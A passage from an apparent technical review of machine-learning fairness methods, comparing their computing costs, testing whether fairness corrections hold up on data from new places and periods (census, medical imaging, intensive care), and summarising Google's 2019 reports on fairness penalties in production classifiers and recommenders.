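Islam and colleagues plotted the times on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rough ordering easier to read than exact ratios. The ordering also partly reflects who wrote the code, which came from several research groups and a public library. Running on one core also puts neural methods such as adversarial training at a disadvantage, because they usually run on graphics processors (GPUs).

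The slower methods brought some benefit on Adult. The table gives averages from fivefold cross-validation for methods that aim for demographic parity. A model that predicts a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate.

| Method | Stage | Accuracy | p%-rule ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | none | 84% | 27% |
| Resampling | data | 77% | 79% |
| Zafar's constraint, with a cap on covariance | training | 76% | 95% |
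| Zafar's constraint, with a limit on the loss | training | 82% | 74% |
| The game by Agarwal and colleagues | training | 80% | 90% |
| Opposite threshold shifts for the two groups | finished model | 76% | 95% |

The game was 3 points more accurate than resampling and also came closer to parity. Across their three datasets, Islam and colleagues found that post-processing was on average 2–5% less accurate than other methods with the same fairness target. Cruz and Hardt, by contrast, found that group thresholds matched or beat every other method. The two studies used different post-processing methods, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Of the three methods Islam and colleagues tested, two change some decisions at random, and the third moves the two groups' thresholds by equal amounts in opposite directions. Cruz and Hardt chose the best threshold for each group and applied it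 to scores from stronger models.

Most methods gave stable results on the Adult dataset once they had 1,000 training records. A developer could therefore narrow down the settings on a small sample, as long as it contains enough people from the smallest group, and use the full dataset only for the final runs.

Islam and colleagues also trained the methods on three versions of the COMPAS data to which they had added errors. All the methods behaved unpredictably, but post-processing methods were generally more robust than the others, possibly because they estimate only a few numbers from the data.

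### Boosted trees on 1.6 million records

Banks and insurers often use *gradient boosting*, which builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) adds a fairness constraint to LightGBM, a popular gradient boosting program. It follows Cotter's Lagrangian approach and updates the multipliers after each new tree.

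The timing tests used the Folktables income task, with 1.6 million records, and a fraud detection task, with more than 500,000 online bank account applications. Each method was limited to 100 trained models.

| Method | Income task | Fraud task |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, no constraint | 4.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| FairGBM | 9.9 hours (2.1 times) | 3.5 hours (2.4 times) |
| Reweighting with random multipliers | 37.1 hours (8.1 times) | 10.3 hours (7.1 times) |
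| Grid search by Agarwal and colleagues | 43.8 hours (9.6 times) | 21.4 hours (14.7 times) |
| Game by Agarwal and colleagues | 99.4 hours (21.7 times) | not tested |

On the income task, FairGBM scored 99% on fairness in the groups' false negative rates, compared with 75% for LightGBM, with similar accuracy. The game scored 94%. Cruz and colleagues left the game out of the fraud test because it produces only yes-or-no decisions, and the bank needed scores to set a threshold that wrongly blocked at most 5% of legitimate customers.

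The game took more computing time than the table shows, because each run used ten of the 100 models to produce one classifier. A finished classifier took about 10 hours, compared with 6 minutes for FairGBM and 3 minutes for LightGBM. The formula R × T predicts only about half an hour for ten rounds.

Some of this difference probably comes from the software. The reweighting method, which uses the same public package as the game, trains one model per setting. In theory it should take about as long as LightGBM, but it took eight times as long. The game took 2.7 times as long as reweighting per model in the budget, and extra training runs to check whether it had finished could account for much of that. A faster implementation might narrow the gap considerably, but it would still have to train a new model in every round.

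Memory can also be a problem. The theoretical guarantees for the game and for Cotter's method apply to a random mixture of the models from all rounds, so the developer has to store every model. For a 100 MB network, 1,000 saved versions would need 100 GB. FairGBM avoids this because each earlier version of a boosted model is the final model without its latest trees, so storing the final model is enough. Many developers keep only the last model and give up the guarantee.

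Some kinds of fairness take much more computing than others. Comparing groups only requires counting the decisions in each one, so doubling the records doubles the work. *Individual fairness* requires similar people to receive similar predictions, which can involve comparing pairs of people. *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* (2021) describes a method in which part of the calculation grows with the square of the number of records. On the Adult dataset, this method took 1,456 seconds, compared with 202 for ordinary boosting, even though it used a GPU and ran 200 boosting steps instead of 1,000. Each step took about 36 times as long.

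### Neural networks

Kliachkin and colleagues ran four constrained training algorithms on a laptop:

- The *augmented Lagrangian* method combines a multiplier with a penalty on the squared violation.
- A smoothed version of it also keeps the weights close to their recent average.
- The *switching subgradient* method lowers the loss while the constraint holds, and otherwise lowers the violation.
- The *stochastic ghost* method solves four small optimization problems at each step, so its steps take longer.

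Convergence guarantees don't cover such networks. The proof for the smoothed Lagrangian, for example, assumes linear constraints. This affects the amount of computing needed, because a developer can't calculate in advance how many steps are enough and has to keep checking the loss and the constraint during training.

The task was to predict income for 17,917 people in Oklahoma, grouped as white people and everyone else. The network had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The table gives test results averaged over ten runs. Disparity is the average distance, in percentage points, between each group's rate and the mean of the two groups' rates. The second column averages the disparities in true and false positive rates.

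| Training method | Disparity in favourable predictions | Disparity in true and false positive rates | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.8 | 15.5 | 20.9% |
| Fairness penalty | 9.1 | 14.1 | 21.1% |
| Switching subgradient | 10.3 | 16.8 | 21.2% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 8.3 | 10.8 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic ghost | 8.6 | 12.3 | 23.9% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 5.8 | 11.4 | 24.4% |

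These improvements are modest, probably partly because the constraint limited the gap in average losses, not the gap in decisions. Test error also varied by 1 or 2 points between runs of the same method. The plain augmented Lagrangian had the lowest disparity in favourable predictions, but it raised the disparity in predictive values from 6 points to 22.

Tuning took much longer than a single run. Kliachkin and colleagues ran each setting five times for 30 seconds. They tried 12 settings for the two Lagrangian methods together (30 minutes in total), 12 for the switching method (30 minutes), 19 for the ghost method (48 minutes) and 7 for the penalty (18 minutes).

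The penalty had the shortest search but was the easiest method to set badly. Raising its weight from 2 to 4 increased the validation loss from 0.42 to 0.68, close to the 0.7 of an untrained network. The loss stayed between 0.42 and 0.46 across all 12 Lagrangian settings. In a second experiment, with five groups defined by marital status, a well-tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained algorithms. These results, from a task with real groups, are consistent with Ramirez and colleagues' finding that penalties are harder to tune.

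On larger datasets, the overhead per run can be small. *Mitigating Bias in Graph Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025) reports training times on the same GPU for networks that learn from connections between people. On a large social network dataset, an ordinary model took 1,787 seconds and three fairness methods took 1,874 to 1,930 seconds, at most 8% more. On a small dataset of basketball players, the ordinary model took 4 seconds and the same three methods took 5 to 11 seconds. Fixed set-up work may explain this larger relative overhead. On another large dataset, one fairness method was 4% faster than the ordinary model, so differences of a few percent may mean little.

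*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) measured the combined time for training, validation and testing. LAFTR, which uses an adversary to remove group information from a network's internal representation, took much longer than simpler methods but did not outperform them.

Some methods add computation to each prediction. *FairNet* (2025) attaches a small correction module to a trained network and activates it only for inputs that appear to come from a minority group. With BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, the module raised the average computation per prediction by just under 4%. It activated for 7% of inputs, and each of those took about 50% more computation. These figures don't include training time.

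### Industrial scale

Few published timings come from training at close to the scale large companies use. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), which trains networks with a certificate of individual fairness, describes a network with 8.4 million parameters as large. A language model with 100 billion parameters is more than 10,000 times larger. The income task in *FairGBM* has 1.6 million records, which is large for fairness research but small compared with the number of transactions a payment company handles.

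The formulas suggest that a constraint that reuses the ordinary batch would add little to each step, even in a very large network. If one run takes weeks on thousands of GPUs, ten rounds of retraining would be impractical for most developers. The formulas omit some overhead that doesn't arise on a laptop. Large training runs divide each batch among many machines, and one machine's share may contain nobody from a small group. The machines then have to pool their group counts before computing the constraint's gradient, and the wait may slow training. A company could measure this overhead by running only a few hundred steps with and without the constraint, but it would still not know how many steps the constrained model needs or how many settings to try.

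Post-processing avoids most of this computation. Suppose a developer trains a network on a million records for ten passes, which takes 30 million F. Scoring 100,000 held-out records to set group thresholds takes 0.1 million F, or 0.3% as much, and finding the thresholds from those scores takes little time. The difference grows when requirements change. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) compares FairBayes and GFB, which adjust thresholds after training, with EPO, which acts during training. FairBayes and GFB only need new threshold estimates to change the balance between fairness and accuracy, while EPO has to retrain the network. GFB took 1.2 to 1.7 times as long to train as FairBayes, but consistently less time than EPO.

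A developer who can't use group membership at decision time usually can't get this saving. For models of the size that most lenders or public agencies use, the extra computing is probably manageable anyway. Even the slowest method in the *FairGBM* comparison took about 10 hours to produce a finished classifier from 1.6 million records.

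## Tests on data from another place or period

Suppose a lender's model accepts 60% of applicants in one occupation and 20% in another. In the city where the lender developed the model, groups A and B are each split evenly between the two occupations, so the model accepts 40% of each group. In a second city, group A is still evenly split, but only 25% of group B work in the first occupation. The same model now accepts 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% of group B, which is 10 percentage points lower than its rate for group A. Testing on held-out data from the first city would not have revealed this gap, because those data have the same mix of occupations as the training data.

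Equalized odds may also fail in the second city, depending on why group B's occupations differ there. Suppose that in the first city 80% of each group would repay, and 60% of repayers and 10% of defaulters work in the first occupation. Within an occupation, the model accepts repayers and defaulters at the same rate. The table gives group B's figures in the first city and in two possible versions of the second.

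| Group B | First city | Second city, fewer repayers | Second city, different jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first occupation | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Would repay | 80% | 30% | 72% |
| Accepted | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 44% | 44% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 24% | 21% |

In the middle version, fewer people in group B repay, but repayers and defaulters each have the same mix of occupations as before. Group B's error rates still match group A's, so equalized odds holds. In the last version, people in each occupation repay as often as before, but more of group B work in the second occupation. Group B's true positive rate drops 11 points below group A's, and both equalized odds and demographic parity fail.

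### When each criterion carries over

The middle version is an example of *label shift*, in which outcomes become more or less common but people with the same outcome have the same features as before. The last version is a *covariate shift*, in which the features change but people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome as before. In a *demographic shift*, only the relative sizes of the groups change.

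Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, give general conditions under which a measured gap stays the same. Here, S is the source, T is the target, X is everything the model uses as input, A is the group and Y is the true outcome.

- The demographic parity gap carries over if P_T(X | A) = P_S(X | A). In words, the people in each group have the same distribution of features in both places.
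- The equalized odds gap carries over if P_T(X | Y, A) = P_S(X | Y, A). Here the features must match within each combination of group and true outcome.

Neither condition involves the sizes of the groups, so a shift in those sizes alone leaves both gaps unchanged. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, if both groups' occupations had changed in the same way, their approval rates would have fallen together and demographic parity would still have held.

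Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied label shifts that differ between groups, as when a disease spreads in one population and not in another. A group's approval rate is then

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where p is its base rate and the two error rates stay fixed. They proved that a useful model can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a shift only if the changes in base rates happen to offset each other. If the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 20 points in one group and by 40 in the other, the first group's base rate has to move exactly twice as far. Equal predictive value is also fragile under these shifts.

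Asiaee and Aryan therefore consider equalized odds attractive where base rates are likely to change. That advice depends on the model's inputs having the same distribution in both places among people with the same outcome and group. A new camera, a different laboratory or another way of recording symptoms would break this condition.

### Bounds for limited shifts

A developer who expects some shift may still want to know how bad the gap could get. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derived upper limits for this. For demographic parity between two groups under covariate shift, the limit is

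gap in target ≤ gap in source + Σ √( β(1 − β) × Var(ω) )

The sum runs over the groups. β is a group's approval rate in the source, and ω is the frequency of a given set of features in the target divided by its frequency in the source. In the occupation example, ω is 0.5 for the first occupation and 1.5 for the second, so its variance is 0.25. The bound is √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25), or 24 points, while the actual gap is 10. The bound is higher because it also covers the case where the applicants who become more common are exactly the ones the model rejects. The bound is most sensitive to shifts when a group's approval rate is near 50%.

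Under label shift, the limit for two groups is

gap in target ≤ gap in source + Σ B × |TPR − FPR|

where B is the largest change in a group's base rate that the developer considers possible. Group B's base rate fell by 50 points in the example, and its true and false positive rates differ by 20 points, so the bound is 10 points, exactly the gap that appeared. When both groups' approval rates move in the same direction, the bound is too pessimistic because the changes partly cancel out.

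This second formula implies a conflict between accuracy and stable demographic parity. A perfect predictor's true and false positive rates differ by 100 percentage points, so each point of change in one group's base rate can add a point to the demographic parity gap. A model that approves people at random has equal true and false positive rates, so changes in base rates don't affect its gap.

Chen and colleagues compared the bounds with census records on 1.6 million people, using models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with separate thresholds for women and men. Differences between states looked more like covariate shift, and changes within a state from 2014 to 2018 looked more like label shift. The label-shift bound overestimated how much the gap grew over time but had the right order of magnitude. The covariate-shift bound for demographic parity was useful only for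 some thresholds. Neither bound covers a *compound* shift, in which features and outcomes both change and neither change is only a result of the other, and the two bounds cannot be added together without more information.

### Across US states and years

In the paper that introduced Folktables, *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues trained income models on one state at a time and tested each on the other 49. The models were boosted trees, either unconstrained or with group thresholds set to give white and Black people equal rates of favourable predictions (demographic parity). Accuracy and the gap between the two groups' rates varied widely across the other states, and either could rise or fall. A model that met demographic parity in its training state often failed to meet it elsewhere.

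The thresholds in that experiment are a post-processing correction. In *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, An, Ding and colleagues (2022) tested a correction made during training. They used the adversarial method LAFTR to train a network on California's census records. The network was fair between women and men in California but unfair when they applied it to other states.

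Time mattered much less than place in Ding and colleagues' tests. They trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly and the demographic parity gap stayed almost constant, both for the unconstrained model and for the three corrected with learning fair representations, the game by Agarwal and colleagues, and group thresholds.

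This is the most encouraging result for fairness constraints under shift, but it covers only one survey over four years of steady economic growth. Changes in individual states may also cancel out in national data. Chen and colleagues trained a separate model for each state and compared women and men. They report that the gap can grow between 2014 and 2018 while accuracy falls. Stability on a survey also doesn't guarantee stability in lending or hiring, where applicants may change their behaviour in response to the model.

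### Dermatology and intensive care

Schrouff and colleagues tested two medical models on patients unlike those in the training data. The first model uses photographs and basic patient information to classify skin conditions into 26 common conditions and an "other" category. They trained it, without a fairness constraint, on about 12,000 cases from a teledermatology service with 17 sites in two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three.

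The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05% on held-out US cases but 12.86% on 1,843 cases from Colombia. A developer who had only the US results could reasonably have called the model fair.

To find out what had changed, the researchers drew a diagram of which variables influence which, then tested each variable in turn. They reweighted the patients so that everything influencing that variable matched between the two places, and checked whether the variable still differed. The Colombian patients were older. After adjustment for age and sex, three skin conditions still differed in prevalence, and the images also differed for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, older women with one type of skin growth had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the US. The shift was therefore compound, meaning that several things differed at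 once, and neither of the conditions for fairness to carry over was met.

The second model uses the first 24 hours of a patient's records to predict whether they will stay in intensive care for more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on data from general intensive care units at a Boston hospital and tested it on data from the same hospital's cardiac units. They then used post-processing, rather than a constraint in training, to correct the model for equalized odds between age groups. The correction used only the general units' data.

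| | General units, before → after correction | Cardiac units, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap between age groups | about 0.05 → 0.00001 | 0.05 → 0.16 |
| Largest accuracy gap between age groups | 7% → 0.8% | about 7% → 11.4% |

The correction nearly removed the equalized odds gap in the general units (the source) but tripled it in the cardiac units (the target). A separate correction removed the demographic parity gap in the general units and slightly increased it in the cardiac units. A likely reason is that the original model served patients aged 45 to 64 worse than others in the general units but better than others in the cardiac units. A correction that favours this age group would reduce the first disparity and add to the second. Amsterdam's welfare model showed a similar reversal when the city moved from stored data to a pilot.

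A constraint applied during training could fail in the same way, since the direction and size of its correction also come from the source data. The intensive-care test covers one model and one pair of patient populations, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Chest X-rays from new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of corrections made during training, reported in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained networks on 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other public collections: one from Stanford, two from Bethesda in Maryland, one from Alicante in Spain and one from Hanoi. They also used skin and eye images to check their results from tests where the training and test data came from the same source.

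The networks had four separate tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, detecting fluid around the lungs, detecting a collapsed lung, and recognizing an X-ray with no abnormality. Yang and colleagues focused on the error that leaves a sick patient untreated, so they compared false negative rates between groups for the three diseases and false positive rates for "no finding". They grouped patients by age, race, sex, or sex and race together.

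They compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

- ReSample shows the network underrepresented groups more often.
- GroupDRO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss.
- DANN trains the network against an adversary that tries to guess the patient's group from the network's internal features.
- CDANN is a version of DANN in which the adversary also takes the diagnosis into account.
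- A moving average of the network's weights is a general technique for making models work better on new data.

Training each combination of task, attribute and method with 12 settings and three random starts produced 3,456 networks. None of the methods caps a disparity, so they are closer to reweighting and adversarial training than to fairness constraints in the strict sense.

#### Results at home

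On held-out Boston images, ordinary networks had gaps of up to 30 points between age groups. For enlarged hearts, the false negative rate differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. GroupDRO and DANN could close that gap while keeping a similar AUROC, and ReSample reduced gaps in some cases. Results for the other diseases and for skin and eye images were similar.

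When predicting "no finding", networks with smaller gaps between groups in false positive rates had lower average precision. They also had larger differences between groups in how well predicted probabilities matched actual frequencies. This second result fits the proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues that fairness criteria like these conflict when base rates differ.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much each network had learned about patients' groups. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier to predict the group from the network's internal features. Networks whose features revealed more about the group tended to have larger gaps, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.82 in the combinations they report. Yang and colleagues suspect that networks use group membership as a shortcut. If older patients in Boston more often have enlarged hearts, a network can improve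 its predictions by using signs of age that have nothing to do with the heart.

#### Results at new sites

Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness in Boston was a less reliable guide to fairness elsewhere. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a network's gap in Boston and its gap on the other collections. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest networks in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more. In half the combinations, a small gap in Boston was therefore misleading or little help in choosing a network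 that would be fair at a new site.

An ordinary network trained at Stanford to recognize normal X-rays had nearly equal false positive rates for women and men there. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. Equalizing the rates at Stanford would not have prevented this gap, because they were already nearly equal.

#### Which networks transferred best

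A hospital buying a network usually has to choose one without labelled images of its own. Yang and colleagues simulated this choice in 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute. They excluded networks with poor overall performance, then used each of eight criteria, all measured in Boston, to pick a network. They compared each chosen network's fairness gap at the new site with that of the fairest available network.

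Choosing the networks whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes this information directly, had the smallest average gap at new sites.

This makes sense if shortcuts are the problem, since a link between age and disease in Boston may be weaker or stronger in Hanoi. But the reported p-values, the smallest of which is about 10⁻¹¹⁷, overstate the strength of the evidence. They come from comparing 1,000 resamples of the same 42 combinations, which are not independent tests because they reuse the same networks and images. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the results for race depend on a single new site. Removing group information can also be medically wrong. Yang and colleagues give the example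 of breast cancer, where sex directly affects risk.

They also note that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to validate clinical AI on outside data and relied on the developers' own assessments. Their results suggest that an assessment based only on a developer's own images would miss many of these gaps.

### Adversarial training in four UK hospital groups

A second study of adversarial training used blood tests and vital signs instead of images. In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to identify COVID-19 in patients arriving at Oxford's hospitals. They used the version of adversarial training that targets equalized odds, with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. The training data came from about 115,000 patients from before the pandemic and 701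 patients with COVID-19 from the first wave.

They then tested the network on Oxford's second-wave patients and on patients at hospital groups in Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire. The table gives the standard deviation of each error rate across ethnic groups, in percentage points, for ordinary and then adversarial training. A lower number means more equal rates.

| Test data | Patients | True positive rates | False positive rates |
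|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 22,857 | 3.87 → 2.24 | 5.74 → 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 4.90 → 4.80 | 3.61 → 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 9.85 → 9.75 | 5.10 → 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 9.64 → 9.54 | 10.39 → 9.70 |

No figure got worse, and AUROC changed by at most 0.01. That is better than the intensive-care result. But the spread in true positive rates fell by 42% at Oxford and by only 1% to 2% at the other three hospital groups. False positive rates improved clearly at Birmingham but not at Portsmouth.

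The numbers for small groups are also very uncertain. Bedfordshire had 144 patients with COVID-19, and 87% of all its patients were white, so a few diagnoses could change the spread by more than the training method did. The results therefore suggest that the correction did no harm at the new sites, but they are weak evidence that it helped.

### Methods designed for shift

Researchers have built methods meant to keep a disparity small after a shift. The methods differ mainly in what the developer has to know about the new place, and each assumes that something stays the same.

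One approach is to use only features that meet the condition for carrying over. In the occupation example, the lender would drop occupation and keep features whose distribution within each group is the same in both cities. Schrouff and colleagues point out that this approach cannot handle changes in how often the outcome occurs, and that a compound shift may leave no usable features, as in their intensive-care example. The approach also makes little sense for images, where the features are pixels.

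#### Without data from the new place

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, designed a method for populations whose group proportions are unknown in advance. It trains 30 logistic regressions on versions of the data with different proportions. It then looks for the weighted average of these models that has the lowest loss while keeping the overall rate of favourable predictions close to a chosen target across a range of proportions.

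This is a stronger requirement than demographic parity. If a model accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall acceptance rate can be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on the mix of the two groups. A small gap between the groups' rates keeps the overall rate steady when the mix changes, but possibly at the wrong level. An agency with a fixed budget would care about both the steadiness of the rate and its level.

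Taturyan and colleagues trained models on California's census records and tested them on 11 other states with different shares of white residents. Their method stayed closest to the target rate in every state, and its accuracy was similar or better overall. Post-processed models and models trained with Agarwal and colleagues' constraints fell below the target in states with more white residents. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it measures distance from a target rate that the other methods were not designed to hit. On the Adult dataset, the new method lost more accuracy than its competitors when the demographic parity gap had to be small.

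The guarantee applies only if the proportions of the groups change while the people within each group stay the same. Real states differ in more ways than this, and the new method's rate varied somewhat between them. The guarantee would not apply in the occupation example, where group B itself changed.

Another option is an audit, described in *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), that calculates the largest disparity a model could have on any population within a set distance of the sample. The distance measures how far the records would have to move to turn one population into the other. In 10,000 trials on a credit dataset, each with a sample of 1,000 people, the worst-case figure was usually at least as high as the disparity on the full dataset. The samples came from that same dataset, so the trials tested protection against sampling error. For a new city, the developer would have to guess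 the distance. If the guess is too low, the disparity there could exceed the audit's figure, and if it is too high, almost any model fails the audit.

#### With unlabelled data from the new place

Features and group membership are often available at a new site before anyone knows the outcomes. Asiaee and Aryan's method uses such data to restore demographic parity after a label shift. It estimates each group's new base rate from the model's scores, corrects the predicted probabilities to match, and sets a new threshold for each group.

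One test of the method used the Adult dataset, with records resampled to change the base rates. When 15% of one group and 40% of the other had a positive outcome, the method reduced the gap in favourable predictions from 19 points to 1, and accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. When the base rates were 8% and 45%, the gap fell from 22 points to less than 1. The resampling kept everything else fixed, which guaranteed that the method's main assumption held.

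In a test on simulated data, most of the benefit came from the new thresholds. Changing the thresholds without correcting the probabilities reduced the demographic parity gap from 10.6 points to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the full method. Both versions require data on every applicant's group. Restoring demographic parity also widened the equalized odds gap from about 3 points to 15.

An and colleagues' method addresses a harder problem, in which the new data contain kinds of cases that were absent from the training data. They distinguish this *domain shift* from a *subpopulation shift*, in which familiar kinds of cases become more or less common. A subpopulation shift alone can make a model less fair. Suppose a model's equalized odds gap is zero on images from one scanner and 20 points on images from another. If the second scanner produces 10% of the images at the original hospital and 90%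 at a new one, the gap rises from 2 points to 18. A developer can prevent this by making the model fair on each scanner's images separately, but only if the training data include both scanners.

For domain shift, they use *self-training*. The network labels a new image if it gives one label a high probability, then learns to give the same label after random changes to the image, such as cropping. Groups with few images labeled this way get more weight. The table shows their results for networks that classify faces as male or female, trained on one photo collection (UTKFace) and applied to another (FairFace). The gap is the difference between racial groups in the percentage of faces classified correctly, averaged over male and female faces and given in percentage points.

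| Training | Gap on UTKFace | Gap on FairFace | Accuracy on FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8 | 9.9 | 74% |
| LAFTR | 2.4 | 9.8 | 74% |
| LAFTR with self-training | 2.2 | 9.3 | 84% |
| LAFTR with group-weighted self-training | 2.6 | 5.7 | 86% |

LAFTR halved the gap on the original photos but not on the new ones. In the X-ray study, by contrast, an adversarial method transferred best on average. Self-training alone improved accuracy by about 10 points and hardly changed the gap. Adding the group weights reduced the gap considerably, though it was still larger than the ordinary network's gap on the original photos. The combined method also reduced unfairness in most states when An and colleagues applied it to the California income model.

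Its theory assumes that random changes to an image can connect old and new examples from the same group. Cropping and colour changes may do this for photographs. Suitable changes are harder to find for a loan application, because altering the income or occupation may change the right answer.

Better image collections could make such tests more demanding. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) presents a face dataset whose visual domains differ more than those of earlier datasets. However, its comparison of fairness methods pools the domains, so it doesn't measure whether a correction that works in one domain also works in another.

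#### With outcomes from the new place

Developers who have a sample with known outcomes can measure the disparity directly and correct it locally. Ding and colleagues compared a national income model with separate models for each state, both with group thresholds. The separate models were 80.2% accurate overall, compared with 79.2% for the national model, and both approaches had a national gap of less than 1 point. A national correction can also leave gaps in individual states that cancel out in the national total.

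Local correction requires enough people from each group at every site, which is hard for a small hospital or lender to achieve. Schrouff and colleagues suggest collecting some data early from the places where a developer expects to use a model, and running the model there first without letting it affect decisions. To compare error rates, a lender might have to continue such a trial for years, until it knows who repaid.

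## Company reports and outside audits of systems in use

Few companies have published how a fairness constraint or penalty in training affected a system they run. The most direct evidence of this kind is three papers Google published in 2019 about production models it trained with fairness penalties, although Google withheld the absolute error rates and reported mainly ratios between groups. Most other public evidence concerns corrections made outside training, or systems whose vendors may not have corrected anything.

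### Google's policy classifier

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google classifier that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy. Google acts against items that score above a threshold, so a false positive harms a user whose item was acceptable. The paper doesn't name the product but compares it to systems that remove abusive comments. Human raters had scored a sample of the items, and a small number of users had shared their demographic information. Google could use the demographic information in training and testing but not when the model judged a new item, so it couldn't set a separate threshold for each group.

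The training loss was

squared error + λ × |Corr(score, group)|

where λ is the penalty weight. The correlation covers only items that the raters considered acceptable, because the aim was to equalize false positive rates. It equals Zafar and colleagues' covariance divided by the standard deviations of the score and of group membership. The model therefore can't lower the penalty just by shrinking all its scores.

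The table gives each group's false positive rate divided by the rate for everyone outside that group. A ratio of 1 means equal rates.

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, no penalty | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Neural network, no penalty | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Neural network with an adversary | 1.04 | not reported |
| Neural network with the correlation penalty | 1.05 | 1.11 |

About three quarters of the improvement for Group 1 came from replacing the linear model with a small neural network, before Google added any fairness term. Adversarial training and the penalty then did about equally well, but Google preferred the penalty because adversarial training was unstable.

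The result for Group 2, which comes from a network with a separate penalty for each group, is less encouraging. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that Group 2's false positive rate did not fall, so the ratio must have improved because the rate for everyone else rose, which is levelling down. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the paper gives the starting ratio as 1.25 in one place and 1.37 in another.

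These ratios also depend on which acceptable items Google compares. For Group 1, the paper gives two ratios for the linear model, 5.3 and 2.62. The lower one probably adjusts for how difficult the items were to judge. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of clearly acceptable items and 20% of borderline ones, regardless of who posted them. If 10% of one group's acceptable items are borderline and 30% of another's are, the groups' false positive rates are 2.9% and 6.7%, a ratio of 2.3. Comparing only the borderline items, or only the clearly acceptable ones, gives a ratio of 1.

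Google measured each item's difficulty by its average human rating. Adjusting for difficulty this way is reasonable if the raters are unbiased, as Beutel and colleagues assume. But if raters are more suspicious of one group's ordinary language, more of that group's items look borderline, and the adjustment hides part of the disparity.

All these results come from stored, human-rated examples. Beutel and colleagues don't report overall accuracy or any test on live traffic. They also warn that the examples reflect how the system worked in the past, since people it served badly may be underrepresented.

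### A recommender tested on random pairs

Recommenders are harder to test because a company learns whether a user likes an item only if it shows the item. The bank in the earlier example had the same problem with refused applicants. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, addressed this problem with an experiment on live traffic. For a small share of queries, Google picked two relevant items at random, showed them in the second and third positions in random order, and recorded which one the user clicked. This is much less risky than lending at random, because a poor recommendation does a user very little harm.

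Google wanted to know whether the recommender ranked a particular group of items too low. The group made up about 0.2% of all items. The measure was *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model scores the clicked item above the ignored one. The fairness penalty was the absolute correlation between two quantities:

- the difference between the model's scores for the clicked and the ignored item
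- the difference in group membership between the two items

Google used half of the random pairs for the penalty and the other half for testing. The table gives the advantage of items outside the group. An advantage of 35.6% could mean that the model ranks the clicked item higher 68% of the time when it comes from outside the group and 50% of the time when it comes from inside.

| Pairs compared | Production model | With the penalty |
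|---|---|---|
| One item from the group, one from outside | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| Both items from the group, or both from outside | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |

The penalty targeted only the mixed pairs and nearly removed their gap. Part of the change came from lower accuracy when the clicked item was from outside the group. Beutel and colleagues argue that some of the old model's accuracy in those cases came from a general preference for items outside the group. The new model ranked the group's items higher than their click rate alone would justify, so that users who wanted them could find them.

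In most live experiments, user engagement stayed about the same, but the group was too small for this to be strong evidence. If its items made up 0.2% of what users saw, even a 20% drop in engagement with them would change the total by only 0.04%.

The fairness result comes from real users' choices, which makes it stronger evidence than a test on old click records. But the random pairs came from items that an earlier stage of the system had already selected. If that stage left out many of the group's items, this test could not detect it. Google also kept training the recommender on new interactions, and the paper doesn't report the gap over time.

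### MinDiff

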